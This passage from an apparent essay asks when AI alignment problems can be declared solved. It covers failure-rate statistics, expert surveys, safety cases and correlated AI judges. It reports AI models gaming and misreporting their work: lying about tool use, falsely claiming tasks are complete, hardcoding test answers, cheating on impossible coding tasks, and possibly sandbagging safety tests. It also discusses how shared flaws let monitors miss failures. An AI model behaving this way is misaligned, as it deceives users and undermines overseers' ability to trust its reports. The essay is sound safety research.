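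The table shows some of their results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting whether work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

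In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues think this was mainly because the simulation did not match the real system closely enough.

None of these problems has been shown to be gone, so none can be closed on those grounds yet. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about one reply in 480, three times as often as GPT-5.2. Measurements of one model are therefore a poor basis for closing a problem in its successor, even when the two are only a few months apart.

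Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. They found none in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies (0.00286%). The rule of three would have given a much tighter limit of about one in 233,000, but an audit could easily overlook a single strange reply among so many. They therefore assumed only that the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds, any of which the audit might miss.

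This bound is more realistic than 3/n, but it still assumes that the audit never misses a pattern with ten examples. The main evidence for that assumption is that the method would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where it was fairly common. A new misbehaviour just below the threshold could still occur tens of thousands of times in a billion replies.

### What deployment doesn't tell people

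The number of conversations is often a poor measure of how many chances the model had to fail. Suppose that only one conversation in 10,000 gives a model both a reason and an opportunity to disable its monitoring. A million clean conversations then contain about 100 real trials. By the rule of three, the model might still disable its monitoring in up to 3% of such cases. If a new product makes them common, the overall failure rate could rise sharply even though the model hasn't changed.

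In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give an example of how much the type of use matters. They repeated the forecasts using public chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, these forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But across the models they studied, the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agentic work, such as misrepresenting whether a task is complete. The older conversations were mostly short chats that gave models few chances to fail in these ways.

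The records also leave out some real use. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also had no data from users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. People who plan to misuse a model may be more likely to choose such settings, so a closure based on this data should not cover the excluded uses.

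Conditions also change during deployment, as developers edit the instructions they give a model, add tools and attract new users. For the typical category of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though updates to the instructions complicate this comparison. A year's total of conversations can therefore be large even if few of them took place under present conditions.

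### Common failures and catastrophic ones

These difficulties are manageable for common failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined 8,600 real transcripts from coding agents and found severe cases of overselling, such as declaring unfinished work done, in 1.8% of sessions. If a new training method eliminated this behaviour, about 170 clean sessions would show that the rate had fallen below 1.8%, and 3,000 would show that it was below about 0.1%. People could read a sample of those sessions to check how much the automated judge misses.

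Such a problem can be closed even if a failure occurs. One failure in n uses raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, which may still be tolerable. A developer could decide in advance that severe overselling in fewer than one session in 1,000 needs no further research, collect enough recent sessions to show that the rate is below this threshold, and reopen the problem if monitoring later finds a higher rate. The problem would be closed only for the model and the kind of work in the sample.

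Catastrophic failures are different because even one is too many. After n clean uses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. At that rate, the next n uses would contain three failures on average, however large n is. If a service handles a billion conversations a day for a year without a catastrophe, the bound is about eight in a trillion per conversation, which still allows an average of three catastrophes in the following year. Lowering the bound to one catastrophe per century would take 300 clean years with the same system, the same kind of use and perfect monitoring. Collecting the evidence would also mean running the risk that people want to rule out.

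Researchers can learn more from a limited number of trials by concentrating on situations where failure is more likely, then correcting for how rare those situations are. Williams and colleagues suggest this for catastrophic failures that a random sample would miss, but they note that it could also miss failures arising from new abilities that old conversations don't require. The method works only if researchers know roughly where to look.

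When a harm is rare, a single confirmed failure can be far more informative than a clean record. In Kaur's comparison, if the elevated harm rate is one in 100,000, a clean run of 520 prompts leaves the odds almost unchanged, while one harmful reply nearly doubles them. That reply also proves that the model can produce the harm, which no number of clean replies can disprove. One confirmed case is therefore a sensible condition for reopening a catastrophic problem, although its absence is not enough to close the problem. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks, state that clean results cannot certify safety, and name the other evidence they are relying on.

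## Whose agreement would count as expert consensus?

Clean test results can't show that a very rare harm is gone, so anyone who wants to close such a problem soon has to ask experts what they think. Sometimes their agreement summarises existing evidence, as when researchers who have read the proof about logical induction agree that it is correct, and anyone who doubts them can read it too. But when no available test settles the question, expert agreement is used in place of evidence. There is then little to check apart from the experts themselves, so it matters who they are and exactly what question they answered.

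### Which problem do they think is solved?

Researchers disagree about whether alignment is nearly solved, partly because they have different problems in mind.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso is among the most confident. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* makes a narrower claim than its title, that intent alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) is basically happening. He cites an experiment in which a model acting as a stock trader, under pressure from its managers, traded on inside information. The rate of this behaviour fell to nearly 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. He concludes that the model was trying to do what it thought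 people wanted. He also observes that the reasoning models write out before they act is mostly honest and has never revealed a plan to take over the world. But he isn't fully certain, and he doesn't treat the problem as closed, since he wants developers to keep doing the obvious things and watching for warning signs.

In January 2026, David Dalrymple, who led the work on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. In July, he put it below 5% in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He explained his reasons in *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a written dialogue with Gabriel Alfour. He thinks recent models have learned a general concept of goodness and no longer merely mirror human values, which makes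 it much easier to get them to behave well. In a companion dialogue, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he says some models are already aligned enough that their further self-improvement would more likely than not go well.

An extinction estimate doesn't show whether any listed problem is solved, though. Dalrymple agrees that models still often try to deceive their users, so he has not declared deception solved. His estimate also covers dangers well beyond alignment, since the interview's notes mention biological misuse and a military first strike. Even a 5% chance of extinction would justify much more research under the rough rule that closure makes sense when p · L is smaller than the cost of continuing.

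The Transformer article accepts that parts of alignment have proved easier than many people feared in the 2010s. Models absorb much about human values from text, and developers can correct mistakes from one model to the next. But it argues that the hardest part, overseeing systems smarter than people, remains untouched. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), calls most current models pretty well aligned but worries about later ones. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* points out that much of people's trust in current models comes from the models' limits, since they couldn't seize power if they tried. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a more hopeful view than its author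 would have given a few years earlier, but still guesses that only 10–20% of the work is done.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, separates two problems in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). Goal alignment is whether a model tries to achieve the goal people set it. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles when its objectives are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unfamiliar. He usually means value alignment when he discusses the research's long-term importance. He considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This judgement is partly about pace, so a lab that scaled more slowly might not need as complete a solution.

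Garriga-Alonso's intent alignment is close to Pachocki's goal alignment, so the two could agree that models mostly do what developers want and still give opposite answers to "Is alignment solved?" But they also seem to disagree about the evidence. Garriga-Alonso relies on models' written reasoning, whereas Pachocki reports that OpenAI can depend on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise in training, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing any reasoning. If Pachocki is right, newer models will provide less of the evidence that persuaded Garriga-Alonso.

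The people who write essays or talk to journalists are not a representative sample of the field. A survey that asked alignment researchers about one listed problem at a time, with its scope stated, would show much more clearly how far they agree. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests, as a first step, asking AI experts in the United States and China what the risks are and which methods of addressing each are most promising. Finke expects contradictory answers and no clear majority at present, but thinks beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent.

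### Expert approval as a treaty condition

Finke mainly discusses an international treaty that would cap the computing power developers may use to train an AI system. The parties would need to know when they could safely raise the cap or end the treaty, which is much like deciding when to remove a problem from a list. Finke looked at agreements ranging from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change and found none that set out specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

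According to Finke, a good exit condition should be accurate, meaning that the parties meet it only when they have adequately dealt with the risks, even if companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper. It should also be verifiable, so that nobody can dispute whether they have met it. These aims usually conflict. Everyone can agree that five years have passed, but that is poor evidence that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is much better evidence but much harder to agree on. Finke also grades each condition on how much freedom it leaves to governments (sovereignty) and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully (precedent).

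| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Precedent | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| No incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| One joint AI project for the whole world | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition for relaxing the limits | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Expiry after a fixed time | Low | High | High | Medium |
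| Withdrawal by one country after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | Medium | High |

Finke treats expert consensus as one way to judge progress in preparedness, a category that also includes safety research and governments' plans for economic upheaval. Expert consensus has no row of its own, so the high grade for accuracy applies to the whole category, and a particular group of experts might deserve a lower one.

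The parties to the treaty could appoint a council of AI safety experts and relax the limits once it approves. They could ask the council for an overall forecast, such as the probability of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. If ending the treaty would hardly raise that probability, the parties could end it. (Finke's wording reverses this comparison, apparently by mistake.) But governments might reject the council's answer because they care more than the council about mass unemployment, or because they are more or less cautious about risk. A government that expects such a disagreement may refuse to sign.

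The other option is to give the council narrower questions. Finke imagines a list like the Millennium Prize Problems, the seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The council would judge whether anyone had solved the problems on the list. One problem might be to build economically useful AI systems with provable safety guarantees. Another might be to build a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain through a complete set of understandable internal features. Finke doesn't recommend any particular problem and doesn't think solving any one of them would be sufficient.

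The comparison with mathematics works only if the entries are equally exact, and small differences in wording could change the verdict. Finke describes an experiment in which well-paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded, but none succeeded on all ten test cases. In a separate public challenge, several people got past every stage within five days. A council whose criterion was "no tester beats every case" could have approved such a system after the first trial and had to withdraw its approval within days of the second.

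A council also doesn't remove the conflict between accuracy and verifiability. Anyone can verify that its members voted yes, but not that they were right, so arguments about whether AI is safe would turn into arguments about whom to appoint. Finke's final recommendation gives experts a smaller role. A new organisation would spend five years working out exit conditions, and the parties would then decide whether to accept them. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

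Finke's grades for the absence of incidents are also relevant to lists of alignment problems. Finke rates this condition's accuracy as medium, which seems too high given the paper's own objections. Someone who wanted to keep the treaty in force could cause incidents on purpose. More importantly, a lack of incidents while the limits apply is weak evidence about what would happen if they were lifted.

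### A survey of sixteen employees

When saturated benchmarks could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic relied instead on expert opinion, from a survey answered by 16 members of its technical staff.

The survey asked whether the model could, more likely than not, replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools and software around it. Earlier surveys had focused on the employees who used the models most heavily, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic explained that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but that people need substantial experience with a model to judge it well.

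The reported result was that none of the 16 thought such a replacement possible, but their first answers varied. Eleven said it was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said the model could already do it. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection.

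The corrections may well have been right, but the procedure could move the result in only one direction. Anthropic mentions no similar follow-up with the eleven who said no, so if one of them had also misunderstood the question, that mistake would have stayed in the data.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, asked whether the follow-up amounted to reminding five employees how important it was not to say yes. Mowshowitz also objected to the 50% cut-off, because ruling something out requires more than judging it unlikely. If all 16 employees had put the probability at 30%, the published result would still have been 0 out of 16. Anthropic also had not said in advance how many positive answers would change its decision. It said only that it would expect a model that had crossed the threshold to receive many, across most or all areas of work.

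Peter Barnett of MIRI called the reliance on the survey "totally against the spirit" of Anthropic's original safety policy, and thought that following it would probably have required a temporary halt to development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the process "objectively nuts", but added that almost nobody was pressing Anthropic or its competitors to do better. Mowshowitz still agreed with the decision to release the model and accepted that it was probably close to, but still below, the threshold.

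Anthropic itself described the case for ruling out this level of ability as more tenuous than for any earlier model, and expected such surveys to become much more ambiguous. It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, though its policy would have required one only if the model had crossed the threshold. The survey was about a model's abilities, but a vote on whether an alignment problem is closed could go wrong in the same ways. Asking for probabilities, following up with everyone and fixing the threshold beforehand would have made the survey's result more convincing with little extra work.

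### Who counts as an expert, and who has left

Even with better questions, someone would still have to decide whose answers count. 商傳媒's *AI安全承諾成挑戰 產業巨頭對風險認知現分歧* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of an article in *The Atlantic*, contrasts two chief executives. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia says that worries about misalignment have no scientific basis, and treats safety as an engineering problem solvable by finding the root cause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI development to slow down so that alignment can keep up. A consensus that had to include both men would be a long way off. Excluding either would require a reason that doesn't depend on his answer, such as a rule that only people who have published research on the listed problem may vote.

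Such a rule would still admit many people who work for the companies being judged. These companies benefit from releasing models, and their employees often hold shares. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the field, argues that people inside AI companies have engaged in extremely motivated reasoning about the value of their alignment work. But excluding these employees would remove many of the people who know the models best, and outsiders often get too little time to learn as much. According to Mowshowitz, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, didn't have enough time to reach a formal assessment.

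Independent researchers have interests too. Garriga-Alonso writes that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger, because their jobs and sense of importance depend on it. An alignment researcher whose grant would end when the problem closed is not a neutral judge either. Opinions that go against the speaker's interests deserve somewhat more weight. Garriga-Alonso gave up a job because of his view, and Pachocki's warning implies that his own company should be prepared to slow down. But even opinions like these can serve the speaker's interests, since a warning about powerful AI can also advertise the power of a company's models.

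The majority view in a field can change when people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20 researchers work on a problem and ten think it is solved. If five of those ten leave because they see nothing more to do, as Garriga-Alonso did, support for closing the problem falls from 50% to 33%. People who leave out of fear shift the result the other way. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Jacob Coxon was quitting Anthropic, and the industry, because he feared nobody would be able to control self-improving systems. If a group of 20 employees were evenly split between worried and confident, and five of the worried ones quit, the confident share would rise from 50% to 67%. A survey should therefore include people who left recently and report their answers separately.

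Experts who agree may also be relying on the same information. Sixteen colleagues who have used the same model and seen the same internal results have not formed 16 independent judgments. Outside researchers often depend on what the company chooses to publish, so a flaw in one widely read test could mislead all of them.

In his dialogue with Dalrymple, Alfour worries that the system being judged may influence its judges. Dalrymple came to believe again in a general concept of goodness largely through conversations with language models. Alfour argues that long conversations with anything change a person's associations and tastes, and that models tend to amplify the parts of someone's thinking that are least tied to reality. Dalrymple agrees that such conversations change people, and accepts that his history will make some readers suspicious. He replies that the way to investigate a model is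 to compare several versions of it under different instructions and see which explanation best fits their answers.

### Every other criterion needs judgement too

A defender of expert consensus can reply that every other criterion also relies on expert judgement. People have to judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing and whether a theorem's assumptions match the built system. A monitor's record of finding no failures is informative only if someone has reasonably estimated how many it would miss. If expert judgement is too unreliable to close a problem, that objection seems to apply equally to benchmarks, theorems and monitoring records.

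The reply is correct that judgement is unavoidable, but some judgements are larger than others. An outsider can read a theorem and check whether it still holds if the agent empties a file instead of deleting it. To judge whether a model could replace a junior researcher within three months, each expert has to combine months of private experience into a single answer. Experts who disagree about a benchmark can point to particular questions or run a new test, and one side may have to concede, but two employees who disagree about a model's potential have much less evidence to show each other.

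Expert consensus is more trustworthy when the experts publish reasons that outsiders could use to prove them wrong. Dalrymple's case for optimism rests on evidence that outsiders can't check. In the dialogue with Alfour, he says that question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture what he has noticed in models at all, but that someone with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. In the July interview, he described his evidence as so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that "I can't even transfer the evidence". He may be right about the models, but a person keeping a list of open problems could close an entry on that basis only by taking his word for it.

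## Can several incomplete kinds of evidence close a problem together?

One piece of evidence is rarely enough to close a problem. When engineers have to combine several incomplete pieces, they often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The practice dates to the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which stresses that engineers should maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

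A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Its author splits a broad claim into narrower ones until a proof, a test result or a record of use can support each one. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to think that a claim is false or that the evidence doesn't support it.

AI companies are still some way from meeting this standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify.

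### A safety case for closing a problem

The method can be applied to a listed problem if the main claim is that the hazard needs no further research within a stated scope. For unauthorised messages from the read-only email assistant, the main claim could depend on three narrower ones:

- The code around the model blocks every attempt to send a message, which engineers could prove.
- The model has no other route to a mail server, which they could check by listing its tools and testing its network access.
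- Neither of these facts changes as the product develops, which they could confirm by monitoring outgoing traffic.

A new calendar tool that emails invitations would give the model another route and invalidate the argument, so adding one is a natural condition for reopening the problem.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false. If each has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 6%, however the errors are related.

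Several tests can also support the same claim in parallel. The conclusion is then wrong only if every test is wrong. If the tests are independent, the chance of that is the product of their error rates, so a few mediocre tests can seem to justify great confidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines four lines of evidence to conclude that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each support only "unlikely", and two claims about training processes each support only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable only to the extent that these four lines of evidence would not all be wrong for the same reason.

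### Correct studies and an overconfident verdict

Researchers cannot safely test a powerful AI system by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests, models deliberately trained to misbehave and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to combine the results into an overall judgement of risk. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that this judgement could be badly overconfident even if every study behind it is correct, because the studies share assumptions, methods and reviewers.

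In one of the paper's examples, ten studies each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). All ten assume the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten fail as evidence, so anyone who counted them as independent would greatly underestimate the risk.

Correcting for this is hard because some connections between studies are unknown and others can appear suddenly. If a model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. Relying on a few key studies makes the connections easier to trace, but then the verdict depends on who chose them.

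Human research has these problems too. The paper gives several reasons why they may be worse when AI agents do the research:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
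- Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. The nine agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment all ran one model, so agreement among them would have been weak confirmation.
- Agents can produce so many studies that people cannot trace how the results depend on one another.
- Some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

These are predictions, and the paper doesn't measure how large the effects are. Automation could also help, since agents can easily repeat a study with a different method. But in most sciences, later experience exposes a mistaken conclusion with tolerable harm, whereas here people might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

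### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose that three tests each pass every safe system and 20% of unsafe ones, and that a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. If the tests are independent, an unsafe system passes all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. After three passes, the chance that the system is unsafe is:

0.008 / (0.008 + 1) ≈ 0.8%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that one shared flaw makes all three tests pass any system, perhaps because they use the same judge and it can't recognise the failure. Each test still passes 20% of unsafe systems overall. Its pass rate for unsafe systems when the flaw is absent, q, must then satisfy:

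0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, so q = 1/9

The chance that an unsafe system passes all three tests is now:

0.1 + 0.9 · (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

After three passes, the chance that the system is unsafe is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. This is more than eleven times the earlier figure, even though each test on its own is as good as before.

| Tests passed | Chance the system is unsafe, independent tests | Chance the system is unsafe, shared flaw possible |
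|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 9.1% |

More tests of the same kind can't bring the risk below 9.1%, because none of them can detect the shared flaw. A fourth test that can't have the flaw would lower the risk from 9.2% to 2.0% if it passes 20% of unsafe systems, and to 4.8% even if it passes half of them. Investigating the flaw directly and ruling it out would lower the risk to about 0.1%.

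In this example, the shared flaw causes half of each test's misses. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies it to AI systems that audit other AI systems. The paper also shows that if the auditors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of auditors provides no more evidence than two independent ones would. The beta factor is hard to estimate because even auditors with nothing in common may miss the same difficult cases.

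### Judges from the same family

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 misbehaved substantially less often than Opus 4.7 and about as rarely as Claude Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model at the time. The two earlier models did much of the evaluation. According to the system card, Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's constitution. Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 also took part in about 2,600 automated audit sessions.

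Models from one family, with similar training, may overlook the same faults, so they could agree on an assessment that is wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases and checked whether the judge gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's. But that check would not detect a fault that the judge overlooks in everyone's work.

The UK AI Security Institute and a company called Andon Labs also ran their own tests, though on fewer scenarios, so the evidence did not all come from one family. The overlap means that agreement among the Claude models deserves less weight than the number of audit sessions suggests, but it does not show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

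AI judges from different companies may still make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two replies and compared their choices with trusted labels. Their main panel of ten judges, five small open models each given two styles of prompt, provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

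In the same study, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three of Google's Gemini models did. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, so changing companies may help in some settings. Hossain and colleagues made their panel more independent by adding five small, weaker open models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was still slightly more accurate by majority vote, because a more independent panel can also contain worse judges.

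Human reviewers can depend on a shared source too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assesses Anthropic's argument. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their review is a useful check on the reasoning, but a false statement in the report could have misled them as well.

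### Sixteen tests that confirm little

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a set of tests can provide much less evidence than its size suggests. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked two abilities it would need to do so: the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind supported this claim with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

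In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers asked whether the results would be more likely if each claim in the argument were true than if it were false, which is the comparison behind a likelihood ratio. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model lacked the abilities as tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

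Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. The reviewers didn't publish numerical likelihood ratios, partly because the evidence overlapped.

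*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) then tried to reuse DeepMind's argument for a hypothetical robot maker deciding whether to let a Gemini 2.5 agent write code for its products. The paper cited the earlier finding of weak confirmation and added that the claims about stealth and awareness rest on the same method of proxy testing. A model that recognised the tests and deliberately did badly could appear to lack both abilities, so showing that either is missing provides a smaller safety margin than it seems to.

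Barrett and colleagues shifted most of the argument to other protections and expected to drop the claim about missing abilities. Physical limits on the robot would hold whatever the code did, and several tools that the agent could not alter would check the code before anyone used it. A dangerous fault would then have to get past the checks and overcome a hardware limit. The company was fictional and most of the evidence had yet to be gathered, so the exercise shows how to design such a case but not that the protections work. The team also changed the imagined decision from deploying the agent to funding further work.

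### Evidence that fails for different reasons

A proof works well with monitoring of its assumptions. In the email example, if engineers overlooked a route to a mail server, the proof doesn't cover it, but monitoring network traffic could reveal a message leaving that way. It could also flag a new tool or connection before any message leaves. Combining the two is much easier than ruling out a rare failure from clean sessions alone. The monitor should read the network directly, because a fault in the assistant might also corrupt its own log.

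Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline a more ambitious combination. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside a company and might sabotage it with false results. Developers would train the agent through debates in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The safety case makes four claims:

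1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction from growing.
4. The agent's working environment can tolerate the remaining errors.

Mathematical proofs would support part of the claim about wrong answers, and measurements would help show that training had worked. Continued training would replace the assumption that the agent behaves the same way after release. The agent would work in an offline data centre that developers reset after each task, which would limit the harm from mistakes.

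The argument still needs all four claims to be true, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the systems have not held back good strategies during training. Buhl and colleagues do not think the case would be strong today. They suggest adding independent arguments, such as tests that try to elicit misbehavior from a model or studies of its internal workings, and think the combined case might be decent even if each argument had flaws.

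The Opus 4.8 assessment shows how a different kind of evidence can reveal cases that the first kind misses. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model's written reasoning included speculation about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. When Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into text, it found signs of the model adapting its behaviour to exploit a grader in about 0.5% of sampled episodes. The two figures are only loosely comparable, and Anthropic considers some of the cases in the larger one benign. Still, the tool can pick up signs that are absent from the written reasoning, which a second judge reading that same reasoning could not do.

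Before treating several results as independent, reviewers should list what could make each one wrong. Any cause that appears on every list needs its own investigation. Reviewers can also plant known failures and check whether different methods miss the same ones. Barrett and colleagues call for this kind of evidence about the robot maker's code-checking tools, because tools that miss the same errors would together catch no more than one of them alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share. If a benchmark, an audit and a deployment monitor all rely on one judge model, a few hundred failures labelled by people could be more informative than thousands more clean results from that judge.

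## Does a closure survive a change in how AI is built?

Evidence for closing a problem comes from particular systems, and the prevailing way of building AI has changed twice since the 2016 list appeared. Such a change can undermine a closure that was reasonable at the time.

In 2016, much of the research on listed problems used agents that started with no knowledge and learned by trial and error in games or small simulated worlds, guided only by a reward. Developers then moved to language models, which learn a great deal of human knowledge from text before they are trained with rewards. From about 2024, developers also began to train language models heavily by reinforcement learning on long tasks such as writing software, with a reward when the work passes an automatic check. Today's agents therefore combine a language model's background knowledge with the kind of reward signal used to train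 the earlier agents.

### Reward hacking goes away and comes back

Amodei and colleagues grouped reward hacking with side effects, as problems that come from the wrong objective. The best-known example of reward hacking in a game followed in December 2016, when Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it circled and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

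Leike and colleagues built a simplified boat race into *AI Safety Gridworlds* the next year. The agent earns reward whenever it crosses an arrow in the right direction, so it can step back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. In another world, the agent has to water tomatoes and earns reward for each tomato that looks watered, but stepping onto a bucket makes them all look watered. The suite covered eight problems, including interruption and safe exploration. Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning agents, and neither could solve the suite satisfactorily.

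The same worlds test something different when the agent is a language model. The 2017 agents had only the reward to go on, but someone can tell a language model to race round the track, and it will probably understand that shuffling over one arrow is not racing. In 2022, a person keeping a list of problems could have argued that reward hacking was becoming obsolete, because the leading systems no longer learned mainly from a score. But even then, developers also trained chatbots on people's ratings, which a chatbot can raise through flattery.

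The argument failed completely once developers rewarded models for code that passes tests. A coding agent can hack that reward by writing the expected answers into the program or a solution that works only on the test cases. Anthropic was running dedicated tests for reward hacking by May 2025, when it published its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025). One of them gives the agent tasks whose checks no honest solution can pass, so the agent must either admit failure or cheat.

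*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites two more recent results on impossible coding tasks, from the developers' system cards. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of samples. These figures can't be used to rank the two models because they measure different behaviors, and an agent can do either one without the other.

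The words "by default" also matter, because Opus 4.7's rate fell to 12.5% when Anthropic repeated its test with an added instruction not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the figures for that model and for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
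| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

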